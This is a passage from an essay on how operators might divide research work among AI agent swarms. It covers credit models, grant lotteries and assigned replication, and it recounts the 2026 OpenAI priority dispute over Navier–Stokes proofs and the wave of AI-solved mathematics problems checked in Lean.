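Kitcher and Strevens showed how credit can spread scientists over rival approaches when nobody has the power to assign them. The operator of a swarm of agents has that power, so it seems the operator could set the spread directly, without using credit. This would also avoid some of credit's faults. Credit can keep scientists on a crowded approach because anyone who left alone would achieve nothing, and it can keep them out of a field because someone famous dominates it.

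OpenAI's groups partly support the argument. OpenAI assigned some of them to A and B and others to C and D, so no prize was needed to keep a group on the less likely answer. Anthropic's nine automated alignment researchers did better when people gave them separate starting directions.

But in the Navier–Stokes case the problem came with a list of possible answers. Usually an operator has to know which approaches exist and roughly how promising they are. A rough idea of the odds can be enough. In the earlier example of ten scientists, an even split between the two approaches gives a 0.77 chance of success, close to the best possible 0.79, while putting eight people on the weaker approach lowers it to 0.67. An operator who knows that she doesn't know the odds can therefore do quite well by splitting the agents evenly. The serious mistakes are being confident in the wrong approach and leaving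 the right one off the list.

Asaria and colleagues argue that no planner can list everything worth trying, because each researcher knows only some of it and much of it is unknown to anyone. They suggest letting agents propose what to try and having the mayor control only the resources. An operator could instead ask a model for a list and assign agents to the items, but copies of one model tend to suggest similar things. When Claude supplied the starting ideas for the nine alignment researchers, many of the ideas were about the same method.

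Competition for computing time reintroduces something like credit, in a milder form. Research City awards grants before the work starts, so a lab that comes second or gets a negative result keeps its grant. If the judges can see each lab's record, however, early winners may keep winning regardless of merit, and in that case the design uses a lottery among proposals near the funding line. Agents can also submit too many proposals, a problem human funders mostly avoid because writing one takes a scientist weeks but an agent very little time. One small call in Research City drew close to a hundred. The operator may have to charge for applications or limit how many each lab can submit.

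An agent may not keep to a direction it is given. In Station, agents chose their own directions and stayed with each for 67 rounds on average, or 55.5 rounds without the supervisor and the self-criticism. Nobody has measured how long they would stay with an unpromising direction that an operator had imposed.

The operator has more reason to assign agents to check results than to assign them to explore. Credit rewards replication poorly, and ordering a replication takes much less foresight than directing exploration, because the claim to be tested has already been made. The operator can tell a tenth of the agents to repeat the others' most important experiments, and forbid them to talk to the agents they are checking.

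All this applies to a single operator. When agents have many owners, nobody can assign them to problems, so how they divide the labor has to depend on some kind of reward. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open mathematical problems and invites people to set their own agents to work on one. A proof checker checks the solutions, and a public leaderboard lists who contributed. At one moment, 75 agents were working on 71 different problems. They were spread almost perfectly, but crowding would be hard with far more problems than agents, and the spread was across problems rather than across rival approaches to one problem. The site also has a "graveyard" of failed attempts and the reasons they failed, which human journals seldom print.

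### The race between operators

OpenAI could decide what its agents worked on, but it was competing with others for priority. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using several companies' models on closely related problems as a personal project. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They were still trying to turn it into a readable paper when OpenAI heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems and started its own effort. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too". Buckmaster announced the pair's results just before midnight on September 7, and OpenAI announced its own about 12 hours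 later.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method, and he raised the concern that private material from their Codex sessions might have played a part. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor.

OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed the pair's user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI says it contacted the pair after finishing its proof, believing they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and offered to release the results together and recognize their priority. It recognizes their priority for the Euler equations with an outside force, but notes that its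 own Euler result is for a fluid without one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but that its Euler proof, according to company mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, used a totally different one.

OpenAI acknowledges that a rumor prompted the effort. The dispute is over whether anything beyond the rumor reached the company or its models, and outsiders would need OpenAI's records to judge that. Neither the timing nor the similarity settles it, because the rumor could explain the timing, and the similarity could come from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which both teams built on and which OpenAI's agents could have read in their copy of the internet.

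Even on OpenAI's own account, the race had effects that the credit models would predict. Rivals who hear a rumor that someone has solved a problem learn that it can be solved, which may attract them more than the new competitor deters them. OpenAI took agents off other problems and put several million dollars of computing into one on which another team was making progress. The pair published sooner than they wanted to, and Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster's apology that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop". Hill and Stein found the same haste among structural biologists. In this case, though, Lean had already confirmed the proof, so the rush made the paper harder to read but did not make the theorem less certain.

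The longer-term danger is that scientists will stop sharing early ideas. They normally have a reason to share, because they have to publish to get credit. Terence Tao, a mathematician quoted in Willison (2026), warns that mathematicians may now have reason to stop sharing promising directions, because a rumor can set off a huge AI effort before the original project has reached its potential. Axios adds that the companies that supply scientists with research tools can also compete with them, using vastly more resources. If scientists hide their early ideas, the next swarm will have fewer neglected approaches to read about. An operator can choose what its own agents work on, but that doesn't keep scientists from hiding their ideas.

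### Solved problems and strong checking

Navier–Stokes was one of many open problems solved in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens within a few months, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone includes apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. Only 21% of the 372 results in that release are counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for lucky exceptions.

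These results are strong evidence that AI can make major discoveries in mathematics, but they provide little evidence about how to organize agents. Some came from people who relied heavily on AI. For example, djbinder notes that Alpöge settled the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 while working with internal Claude models. If almost all of OpenAI's October results came from lone agents, most of that success needed neither a forum nor a division of labor among agents working on the same problem. People had already divided the labor by writing down thousands of separate problems.

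Strong checking makes it practical to attempt many problems even when most attempts fail. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, so roughly nine in ten attempts led to no released result. A mathematician who failed that often would have no career, but a failed run uses only computing time if something reliably separates the failures from the successes. A complete Lean proof does this for 42% of the 372 results. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, which for the result on the zeta function means reading nine lines. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at the frontier.

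Errors could also spread from one result to another. One paper in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new papers in the release, so a mistake in either would leave the result unproved. A team that relied on human referees would need all three papers checked before it could trust this result.

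OpenAI has published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. For the rest, outsiders can check the proofs but can't see which approaches the agents tried, how often they repeated one another, or whether their failures had something in common. This matters less in mathematics than in other fields, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how varied the search for it was. In Research City, several labs ran entirely computational tests of one claim about training language models and still disagreed. They can't use a proof checker like Lean to decide whose data and accounting to trust.
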